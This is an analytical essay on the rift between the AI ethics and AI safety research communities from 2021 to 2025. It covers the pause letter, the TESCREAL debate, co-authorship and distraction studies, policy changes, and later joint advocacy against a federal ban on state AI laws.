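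On 31 March Gebru, Bender and their two listed co-authors on the Stochastic Parrots paper published a joint reply through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which they had proposed in 2021. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they gave watermarking as an example but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas. They were not surprised that a longtermist organisation had written such a letter, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

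DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributed the harms of AI to "people and corporations deploying automated systems". Its four signatories named three harms: companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale to make products that enriched a few owners, synthetic media spread prejudice and made it harder to know what was true, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would prevent exploitative working conditions and require companies to disclose their training data, tell people when they were looking at synthetic material, and answer for what their products produced.

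Gebru and colleagues opposed the AI race as firmly as the letter's signatories did. They described it as "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", and blamed the profit motive. They also objected to the idea that society must adapt to whatever a few privileged people decided to build. They therefore opposed the six-month pause for different reasons than another opponent quoted by Fortune, who thought a government moratorium would be anticompetitive and terrible innovation policy.

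| Subject | Future of Life Institute | Gebru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ever-larger models | Pause training above the level of GPT-4 for at least six months | Stop treating the race as inevitable; no fixed limit |
| Synthetic media | Develop watermarks and ways to trace the source | Make it always clear when material is synthetic |
| Training data | No specific request | Companies must document and disclose it |
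| Responsibility for harm | Legal liability, audits and certification | Companies must answer for their products' output |
| Workers | Help society cope with economic disruption | Prevent exploitation in the making of AI |
| Main fear | Losing control of machines and of civilisation | Companies gaining power and escaping control |

### Why shared support for restraint did not lead to joint action

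The Future of Life Institute wrote the letter without the people whose support would have made it a joint appeal. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. Other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The institute did not mention consulting any of the four people who wrote "Stochastic Parrots". They might have refused to help, but they could have told the institute that its first footnote misrepresented them.

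The institute's connection with Musk gave critics a reason to distrust the letter. The Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer. Musk was an early backer of OpenAI who had left on bad terms, so critics could suspect him of wanting to hold back a competitor. He founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year he signed. Bengio, Critch and thousands of other signatories had no such motive, but they drew less press attention. Someone also shared the letter on social media before the planned date, and pranksters added false signatures, including that of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

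By then, many people also distrusted longtermists. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that experts had pointed out that several of the letter's organisers and supporters were longtermists, and that critics linked longtermism to the eugenics movement. After the collapse of FTX and a year of angry tweets, ethics researchers had reason to suspect that a longtermist organisation offering them common ground had other motives.

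The institute tried to answer its critics in a set of questions and answers published on the same day as the four authors' reply. It acknowledged that AI of any capability could cause discrimination, misinformation, environmental damage and concentrations of economic power. It said that it had supported other measures against these harms, including the European Union's AI Act, and that work on present and future dangers was "not mutually exclusive". To people who thought artificial general intelligence was hype, it replied that existing systems were already dangerous enough, citing research from 2022 in which a program for designing medicines proved able to design chemical weapons. These points should have been in the original letter, so that its tens of thousands of signatories would have endorsed them too.

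Even a better letter would have left a disagreement about the remedy. The institute behind the pause letter said the pause would not apply to systems already on the market, so it would not have helped a worker underpaid for labelling training data or a man arrested because of a faulty translation. Companies would also have helped write the safety rules, a role that Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* rejected for them. The New York research institute wanted governments to pass enforceable rules that protected people's rights, starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022. It referred readers to the four authors' statement for a list of the harms.

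But the two programmes also needed each other. The institute answered Mitchell's question about what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by suggesting a limit on the computing power used in a training run. OpenAI had refused to publish how much computing power it had used for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have said where the limit lay or whether a competitor had crossed it. To enforce a pause, regulators would first have had to make companies disclose how they trained their models, which is what Bender and her co-authors had been asking for since 2021. Bender and her co-authors, in turn, could have used the attention and signatures that the letter attracted.

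Later in 2023, VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported a statement on AI harms signed by both Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the AI Bill of Rights at the White House, shared it along with a working group's opinion that both present harms and uncertain future hazards deserved urgent attention. The statement shows that Gebru was willing to sign alongside people from a company that had once been part of her dispute with Google. It is weaker evidence of an alliance with AI safety, since DeepMind employed many researchers who did not work on catastrophic risk.

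The letter left a strong impression of two opposing camps. Bristow and colleagues write that criticism of it from people who were also trying to reduce AI's harms brought the tension between AI ethics and AI safety to much wider attention.

### Hinton's comparison and Bender's objection to "schism"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. That summer, Rolling Stone quoted him in an article about women who had tried to warn the public about AI. He considered the possibility that machines would become much cleverer than people and replace them a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to ..."

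According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out those last 14 words when they quoted Hinton in a paper the following year. He calls the cut malicious but doesn't show that they meant to deceive anyone. Still, readers of the shortened quotation would not have learned that Hinton wanted urgent action on discrimination. In the full sentence, Hinton distinguishes how bad a danger is from how soon people must deal with it, and a lesser danger can be more urgent.

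The missing words would still not have satisfied Hinton's critics, because he ranked discrimination below AI takeover, which they thought was a fantasy. They also had reason to ask what his call for urgency meant in practice, because he had not publicly defended Gebru and Mitchell when Google dismissed them. An accurate quotation would have shown readers that Hinton and his critics disagreed about priorities, without suggesting that he was indifferent to racism.

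By then journalists were asking about a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. In July 2023 Bender objected to the word because it implied that the two had once been united. She had a good case, since the two fields had separate origins and funders before GPT-3 existed, and only a few people worked in both.

The correction also matters for anyone who hoped to bring the two sides together. If they had split over a particular event, an apology or a compromise might have repaired the damage. Since they had never been together, they would have had to build trust from nothing during a public argument. Bender's history does not rule out cooperation, because groups with no shared past often campaign for the same law, usually without first having to agree on where their organisations came from.

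### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres went further than denying a shared past with AI safety. They argued that AI safety shared its past with the people racing to build powerful AI. They set out the case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper published in April 2024 in the same special issue of *First Monday* as the study of how people joined the safety community. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements:

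| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go far beyond human limits, for example by living indefinitely |
| Extropianism | An optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1980s and 1990s, committed to endless improvement |
| Singularitarianism | Machine intelligence will soon transform the world abruptly, and people should help that go well |
| Cosmism | Humans and their intelligent machines should spread through the universe |
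| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better; here, the community around LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can, using evidence and reasoning |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Torres explained the origin of the acronym in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a recorded conversation with Gebru. The paper had to link the same people to several movements, and listing every link made the text unmanageable. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, a founder of longtermism and close to the rationalists, and his Oxford institute had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the influence of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

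Gebru and Torres began by asking why companies treated artificial general intelligence as an obvious goal when nobody had defined it well. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces the paper, they trace much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. In their account, transhumanists inherited from it the ambition to produce superior beings, and the later movements transferred that ambition to machines. They argue that rich people who share these beliefs fund both the companies building the machines and the researchers trying to make them safe, and that companies can then use the language of safety to avoid accountability for the harm they already do.

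Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. An engineer can test a bridge or a translation program because its makers have said what it is for. Nobody can list the conditions under which a machine meant to do everything should work, or therefore test whether it is safe. They recommended building systems for well-defined tasks instead. Critics paid less attention to this part of the paper, although safety researchers who worry about unpredictable abilities in large models could have accepted most of it.

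Häggström found another version of the argument in a podcast interview with Torres from February 2024. Torres said that safety researchers who now called for a slowdown could not be trusted, because they would join the race to superintelligence as soon as they thought someone had solved alignment. Torres considered superintelligence an inherently Western and colonial project, and therefore a mistake even if it were well controlled.

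The feeling behind the paper was plain by April 2024. On April Fools' Day, Hanna and Gebru (2024) opened an episode of a podcast about AI hype by joking that they had seen the light and were going "all in on AI safety". They could count on their listeners to find the idea ridiculous.

### Replies to Gebru and Torres

Häggström, who had signed the pause letter, thought it absurd to group AI safety with accelerationism, the belief that companies should develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. After reading Torres, he conceded that the grouping was partly justified. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 naming extinction as a risk of AI, but their companies kept racing to develop it. Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI and the careers of Anthropic's founders are further evidence that the two groups shared people and money.

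But he objected to what he called "grievance archaeology", digging up a movement's links to discredited ideas. The objection is sound, because an idea's origin does not show whether it is true. Karl Pearson, a committed eugenicist, developed much of modern statistics, and AI ethics researchers use his methods whenever they measure how strongly a model links a group of people with negative words. Likewise, whether a machine more capable than humans would resist being switched off does not depend on what Bostrom's friends believed.

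In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan questioned whether the label was informative. Brennan described TESCREAL as a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, which is a much weaker claim than calling it a single ideology. The acronym is useful to a historian tracing who knew whom, but it is a poor guide to what any particular person wants, because effective altruists include people who spend their careers on malaria or chicken welfare, and many people who want to build superintelligence have no interest in effective altruism.

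The label also hides a bitter disagreement about AI itself. Shared intellectual origins cannot explain why some of the people it covers want to stop the AI race while others want to speed it up. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page had called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and had reportedly dismissed efforts to protect humanity from it as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, said that AI might displace humans and that "we should not resist succession". Safety researchers consider that the worst possible outcome. Prospect described a similar conflict at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board, some of whose members feared that AI could destroy humanity, briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

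When the acronym first spread on Twitter, some LessWrong members had responded more gently. Christopher King's *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community* recommended understanding and kindness. King thought both sides cared about people and disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to surpass humans soon. He wrote to Gebru praising the Stochastic Parrots paper for showing that humans choose whether to build such systems, and sent a similar message to Bender. He invited others to do the same, partly because he feared that members of his own community were sending harsh messages. Several critics had said they feared for their physical safety.

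King also suggested that rationalists join AI ethics groups to make the groups more rational. He wrote that they should do it openly, so that others would see "bridge building instead of infiltration". He meant well, but his suggestion would have confirmed the suspicions of readers who already thought the rationalists were trying to take over the subject. He also assumed that the critics were not interested in arguments about existential risk. This was unfair to Bender, who had published a detailed argument about what language models could and could not learn.

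Häggström proposed that AI safety and AI ethics ally against accelerationists, since both wanted companies to proceed with caution. He recommended that safety researchers talk less about distant generations and more about the danger to everyone alive now, which might remove one cause of offence. He did not think ethics researchers had good reasons for dismissing existential risk. In what he admitted was the most speculative part of his essay, he suggested that those committed to social justice found it hard to think about a disaster that killed rich and poor alike. A simpler explanation is that many ethics researchers, like Bender, did not believe language models were on the way to superintelligence.

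Torres is probably right about what many safety researchers would do after solving alignment. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others have said for years that a well-aligned superintelligence could bring enormous benefits, and few of them want to ban it forever. But nobody had solved alignment in 2023, and most safety researchers who signed the letter doubted that anyone soon would. Until someone did, they and Torres had reason to oppose the same training runs. They could have postponed the argument about whether humanity should ever build superintelligence, as Stix and Maas had recommended two years earlier for disagreements of this kind.

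## What the split cost each side

By 2024 AI ethics and AI safety researchers had been quarrelling in public for two years, and each group thought the other had harmed its work. Ethics researchers complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming, while safety researchers complained that their critics dismissed a real danger as advertising. Few people have tried to measure this harm. Researchers have measured how rarely the two communities write papers together, and whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms, but claims about lost influence rest on arguments and examples.

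### How rarely the two communities wrote papers together

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, ethics and security, including FAccT, held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those about other subjects, which left 6,442.

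The two researchers classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. The researchers then labelled authors according to their papers, dropped everyone with only one paper, and drew a network of the remaining 4,564, linking any two who had written a paper together.

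One study found that 83.1% of collaborations took place within either the safety or the ethics camp. It also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random on the same network. A safety author was therefore about a fifth less likely to be linked to an ethics author in this way than chance would predict.

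| Measure | Found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author links that stay within one camp | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Links between papers with a shared author that stay within one camp | 71.2% | about 52% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the camps that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

The last two baselines come from the shuffled labels, and the first two follow from the study's other percentages. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. For every 100 links between the camps, that implies about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

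(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The sum comes out exactly, but only if there are two groups of authors, and 51.0% of the authors in the network were mixed. The calculation must have included them, because without them there would be no links between the camps and the figure would be 100%. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, since their joint paper would have to be both. It seems that Roytburg and Miller counted each mixed author on whichever side the author's papers leaned towards. If so, many of the collaborations "within one camp" involve people who had used the vocabulary of both.

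The labels also exaggerate the separation because a joint paper's keywords count towards each co-author's label. For somebody with only two papers, one joint paper supplies half the label. Collaborators therefore tend to get the same label because they collaborated. Comparing papers avoids most of this problem, since each paper's label comes from its own words. That comparison still shows a division, but a milder one, with only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper leading to another safety paper.

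Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the camps depended on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 of them, lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes. With the ethics and safety labels shuffled among authors, the share was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific people connecting the whole network, whichever side they are on. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 50 best-connected authors, the next 1% lay on 13.2% of the shortest routes, close to the 14.1% with shuffled labels.

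Keywords also only roughly identify who belongs to each camp. A computer scientist who makes image recognition more robust may count as a safety author without having thought about extinction. The study left out preprints (papers posted before or without peer review), which make up much of safety researchers' published work. The data begin in 2020, so they cannot show whether the dispute at Google pushed the camps further apart.

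### Whether separation harmed the research

Separation between two fields does harm if researchers do the same work twice, or if one field already has an answer that the other needs. A lack of joint papers is not a cost in itself, and separate groups may find things that a merged one would miss.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared all the papers from two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, with 1,780 safety papers, some of them preprints. Researchers in both fields study faulty benchmarks, undocumented training data, the misuse of AI, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain, but rarely in the same way. An ethics researcher might ask whether people turned down by an automated system get an explanation that helps them challenge the decision. A safety researcher is more likely to examine which components of the model produce its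 behaviour. Safety researchers had hardly used methods that involve affected people in design, and ethics researchers had hardly adopted circuit analysis, which traces a calculation through a neural network.

Serious discussion of the other field was missing from 95.4% of the papers. A paper about bias in hospital software has no particular reason to discuss machines that resist being switched off, so the figure doesn't measure how often such discussion would have helped.

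*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together to avoid "inefficient specialisation". Such specialisation is a problem when, as DeepMind's 2021 list of harms notes, reducing a model's toxic output makes it worse at handling the language of marginalised groups. An engineer who checks only whether a filter blocks abuse will miss the damage to those groups, and an ethics researcher who studies only the finished product may not know how to fix the filter. Nobody has counted how often either happens.

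### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

According to the distraction argument, talk of future AI catastrophe takes attention and resources away from present harms. *AI and the falling sky*, a paper from the University of California, San Francisco, argues that the headline-grabbing nature of existential risk draws attention away from sharing AI's benefits and risks fairly. It also argues that famous technologists who lead public debates on ethics have conflicts of interest.

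The argument needs a fixed supply of attention, as Häggström points out, and the supply may grow. Write E for the attention that ethics receives, T for the total attention to AI's dangers and s for the share that goes to ethics:

E = s × T

If warnings of extinction cut the ethics share from 50% to 30% but doubled the total, ethics would receive 20% more than before. These numbers are only an illustration, and evidence is needed to show whether the total grows enough to offset the smaller share.

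In 2023 a researcher named Friedrich surveyed 82 students about AI safety and bias as a project for an AI safety course, according to the abstract BlueDot Impact published. Some students answered questions about safety first and others began with bias. Starting with safety did not make students less concerned about bias, and it slightly increased their support for policies against it (an effect of 0.23). Starting with bias had no clear effect on their views of safety. Students who worried about one also tended to worry about the other, with a correlation of 0.28, though with so few respondents the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.47. The experiment can rule out little except that thinking about one set of problems distracts students very strongly from the other.

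Two political scientists at the University of Zurich provided much stronger evidence. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group, which read none, each participant read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in content.

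Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely it was to do it within ten years, and how much it would matter. Reading about extinction raised their rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows its effect on their ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
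|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the estimated effects on concern about those harms should be negative, and only one is. That estimate, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05). The drop did not reappear in the third experiment, whose result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. But the third experiment was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate more statements. Of the positive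 estimates, only the first remained clearly significant. Together, these results suggest that the headlines had little or no effect on concern about present harms.

Respondents in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Bias, misinformation and job losses worried them most, which suggests that warnings about extinction had not come to dominate public concern about AI by 2024.

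The experiments showed people only five headlines, far fewer than they would see in months of news, and recorded their answers immediately afterwards. Respondents could also rate every danger as serious, whereas editors and ministers have to choose between them because space and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the questions about political agendas, funding and regulators open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

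### Press attention, grants and policy in 2023

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and considered himself closer to the safety side, collected some evidence about institutions to see whether ethics had lost ground after that spring's pause letter. Häggström thinks it points quite clearly to a net gain for ethics, though there were too many other influences to prove a cause.

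Grunewald looked at policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the parallel with environmental campaigning. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit in November gave less space to present harms. Three of its four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the other dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness.

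A rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a moderate fall in searches about copyright and a moderate rise in searches for Emily Bender and for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. For ten of the 14 topics in the search data, the estimated effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The statistical model assumed that general interest in AI was the only common cause of searches about existential risk and searches about the other topics, which is hard to believe of a year when ChatGPT was constantly in the news.

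The grants rule out a sudden collapse in funders' interest in AI's present harms, but they could not reveal a slow decline, because funders plan grants months ahead. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years, or about $333,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, or $550,000 a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

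None of this shows what ethics organisations would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, and it leaves out the companies. In July 2023, just after Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on the largest models, Lazar and Nelson noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* that big AI firms said they were investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. These cuts are the best evidence that safety work distracted from present harms, because the same managers were deciding both budgets. But a company might have cut those teams to save money, whatever its safety researchers were saying.

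*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, found little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, since attention to those harms had held steady or grown alongside such talk. That is right about the public, but the evidence on companies and governments is too thin to support either side.

### Who asked whom to step back

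Häggström found that most of the calls to step back came from ethics researchers. Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google and now led the messaging service Signal, dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The journal Nature ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Häggström drew on his own reading and conversations, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have since provided a partial test. They had a language model score every paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two. They classed a paper as "radical confrontation" if it engaged closely with the other field but only to reject it. This applied to 1.48% of ethics papers (about 26) and 0.34% of safety papers (about 6). Among papers that mentioned the other field, the shares were 5.5% and 0.9%.

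The scores are somewhat unreliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the 172 papers that the model first placed outside the disengaged group, along with 100 of the others. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgements, so the higher figures are not independent confirmation. Still, errors alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

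Häggström's claim therefore holds for published papers, but it proves less than it seems to. One of the confrontational papers argues that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack, which is a factual argument rather than a demand for silence. The sample also leaves out tweets and most forum posts, where the safety community's rudest remarks appeared.

An ethics researcher could also reply that people with money and senior jobs at AI companies don't need to ask anyone to step back, because they can ignore their critics. Jack Clark's admission that some long-term policy specialists ignored immediate harms supports this reply. But ethics researchers ignored safety too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers never referred to the other field, compared with 60% of safety papers.

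Ethics researchers took a risk when they complained that existential risk was a distraction, because the complaint also suited people who disagreed with them about almost everything else. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, also warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. In a debate that June, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts in the ethics camp, argued alongside Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, against the claim that AI poses an existential risk. Häggström calls LeCun an accelerationist.

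### What safety researchers lost

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed, could have helped safety researchers as few others could at the time. Both were known outside computing, and thousands of people, including members of Congress, supported Gebru. Safety researchers in 2021 had nothing like this public support, and an alliance would have given them some of it.

Gebru and Mitchell also knew what happens when a company objects to an employee's research. A safety researcher at a company could have learned from them to get the review rules in writing and to find a co-author outside the company, as Gebru did with Bender. Safety researchers might have thought these lessons unimportant in 2021, but anyone who planned to report that an employer's model was dangerous would have needed them.

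The greatest loss may have been in work on accountability, which Andrew Critch had ranked among the most useful subjects for preventing extinction. Safety researchers, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, continued to treat governance mostly as a matter of making systems robust and reliable, while ethics researchers asked who would be liable when something went wrong. Lazar and Nelson thought safety's technical agenda could not deal with even AI's future dangers unless researchers also studied the institutions and people around the machines.

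Safety researchers also missed a way to interest the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, and messages about existential risk did worst in every group. The paper argues that campaigns about everyday worries can create "policy demand", which resembles what Critch called governance demand in 2020. A message test can't show that people won over by fears about jobs would also support rules against catastrophe. The jobs message also wouldn't have worked as well in 2021, when few people had used a chatbot that could do their work. But the test suggests that safety researchers had chosen to campaign alone on the hardest subject.

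### What ethics researchers lost

Ethics researchers missed out on technical help. Safety researchers were developing ways to look inside neural networks, and Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors could use these methods to find out why a model treats two groups differently. They add that ethics researchers' recommendations can be too vague for engineers to act on. People who build models could have turned more of the ethics agenda into tests that a company must pass.

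Ethics researchers also lost access to money, though an alliance might not have brought them much of AI safety's funding. Many AI safety donors ranked causes by the number of lives at stake and would probably have kept funding work on extinction risk first. Ethics researchers who had just seen how Google treated its critics also had reasons to refuse money from a fortune made at Facebook.

Quarrels among critics made them look less useful to politicians. In the Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), the ethicist Wendell Wallach described the response when the American senator Chris Murphy, who wanted to regulate AI, tweeted that something was coming and "we aren't ready". AI researchers and ethicists who also wanted regulation told him that he did not understand the technology and was spreading hype. Murphy accused one of them of trying to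 keep people like him out of the conversation. Wallach thought both sides had a point, but he feared that vested interests would find it easier to dismiss a divided field.

Governments were meanwhile setting up institutes for AI safety, and the name helped determine whose concerns came first. Ethics researchers had some influence at the start but soon lost it. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on societal problems such as bias and AI-generated disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). According to a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press, the new institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks. Much of the safety agenda survived under the heading of security.

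### The American cuts of 2025

In the United States, safety researchers did no better than ethics researchers. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 aimed to remove "ideological bias" from AI development and revoked the Biden administration's policies. In a new research agreement sent in early March, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told scientists at organisations working with its AI Safety Institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

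The earlier agreement had strongly encouraged work on finding and correcting discrimination based on gender, race, age or economic inequality. In April, Whitford (2025) confirmed in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the order against ideological bias was reaching government scientists and their partners. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) then recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guide to managing AI risks. The Stochastic Parrots paper had covered all three in some form.

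In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of the group of outside organisations and gave it new goals, including the adoption of American AI. Some work from both sides survived. One of the group's six teams will write standard templates for documenting training data and models, much as Gebru's and Mitchell's team did with Model Cards. Another will share ways to test for chemical and biological dangers.

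The American government listed the vocabularies of AI ethics and AI safety together and removed both, which is evidence against the view that the two mainly compete with each other. Safety researchers had good relations with AI companies and had stayed away from the ethics critics, but the government still cut the word "safety" as part of a campaign against ideological bias.

The split does not explain the decision, however. The new administration had political reasons for opposing fairness research and wanted fewer rules for AI companies, so a joint protest would probably have failed. The split may have mattered more in Britain, because a minister can keep one agenda and drop the other when supporters describe them as rivals. But there is no evidence that British ministers reasoned this way, and the change also fitted their wish to stay close to Washington.

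### Could a joint campaign in 2021 have slowed scaling?

The largest cost of the split may have been a missed chance to slow the race to build bigger language models. A campaign in 2021 would have had some ways to pressure the companies.

The AI labs' own employees had the most direct influence. GPT-3 had only 31 authors, and few people knew how to train a model of that size. If a dozen of them had refused to start the next one until outsiders had reviewed the plans, their employer could not easily have replaced them. Donors and investors such as Open Philanthropy and Dustin Moskovitz could have made outside review a condition of their money. Universities and conferences could have refused papers about models whose training data nobody had documented. Some computer scientists were already refusing to review Google's work.

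The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a month after the Stochastic Parrots paper appeared. The first draft sorted systems by their uses and had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-3. The two communities could have asked for such rules together. Outside audits would have been an obvious demand because, as an essay in TIME later argued, audits had already exposed bias in face recognition and might one day catch a system that was escaping human control.

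The timing was favourable in some ways. Only a handful of companies were training very large models, none had a product with a hundred million users, and a delay would have hurt them far less than one two years later.

The campaign would more likely have failed. Employee protests had not stopped Google from expanding its plans for language models, and no leading company paused after the 2023 letter, even with the publicity that followed ChatGPT. A campaign in 2021 would have had to persuade the public to worry about a technology that most people had never used. The EU's AI Act became law only in 2024, more than a year after GPT-4 went on sale, so European rules would have come too late for at least one generation of models.

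Safety researchers also thought they had time. Häggström recalls that in 2020 and 2021 people usually expected the decisive breakthrough to be decades away. The most respected forecast of the period, by Ajeya Cotra, put the middle of its very wide range around 2050. A safety researcher who believed this had little reason to anger the leading laboratories for the sake of a short delay. Forecasts became much shorter soon afterwards.

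Even if the campaign had succeeded, it might have caused only a short delay. Suppose it had won a three-month outside review before each training run larger than GPT-3's, and a company had needed two such runs to reach GPT-4. The reviews would have added at most six months to the 34 between the two models. The delay would have been shorter in practice, because engineers would have spent the time improving their software and gathering data. A company outside the agreement could also have used the time to catch up.

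The campaign might have achieved more by asking for information rather than delay. A rule requiring companies to disclose their training data and computing power would have been easier to obey and harder to oppose, and a few funders and conferences could have started it without a law. OpenAI published a fair amount about GPT-3 in 2020 and very little about GPT-4 in 2023. If disclosure had become normal in between, the people who signed the pause letter could have specified how large a model they wanted to stop.

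## Where the two camps have since worked together

In 2025, AI safety groups and AI ethics groups began signing the same letters to the United States Congress in defense of states' right to pass their own AI laws. The groups could sign without agreeing on why AI needed laws.

### The federal ban on state AI laws

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the states wrote their own rules on subjects from deepfakes to automated hiring decisions. In 2025 Senate Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, sponsored by Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, into their budget bill. In the last hours of negotiation, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed on a milder five-year version. It would exempt child safety laws and other general laws, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

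On 30 June more than 130 organisations asked senators to reject this compromise as well. They argued that many of the state laws would fail the test because legislators had written them to deal with AI, so they burdened it by design. Their example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, signed. So did Data & Society, which had responded to it by calling for enforceable rules against existing harms. The signatories wrote about children, artists and consumers and did not mention extinction.

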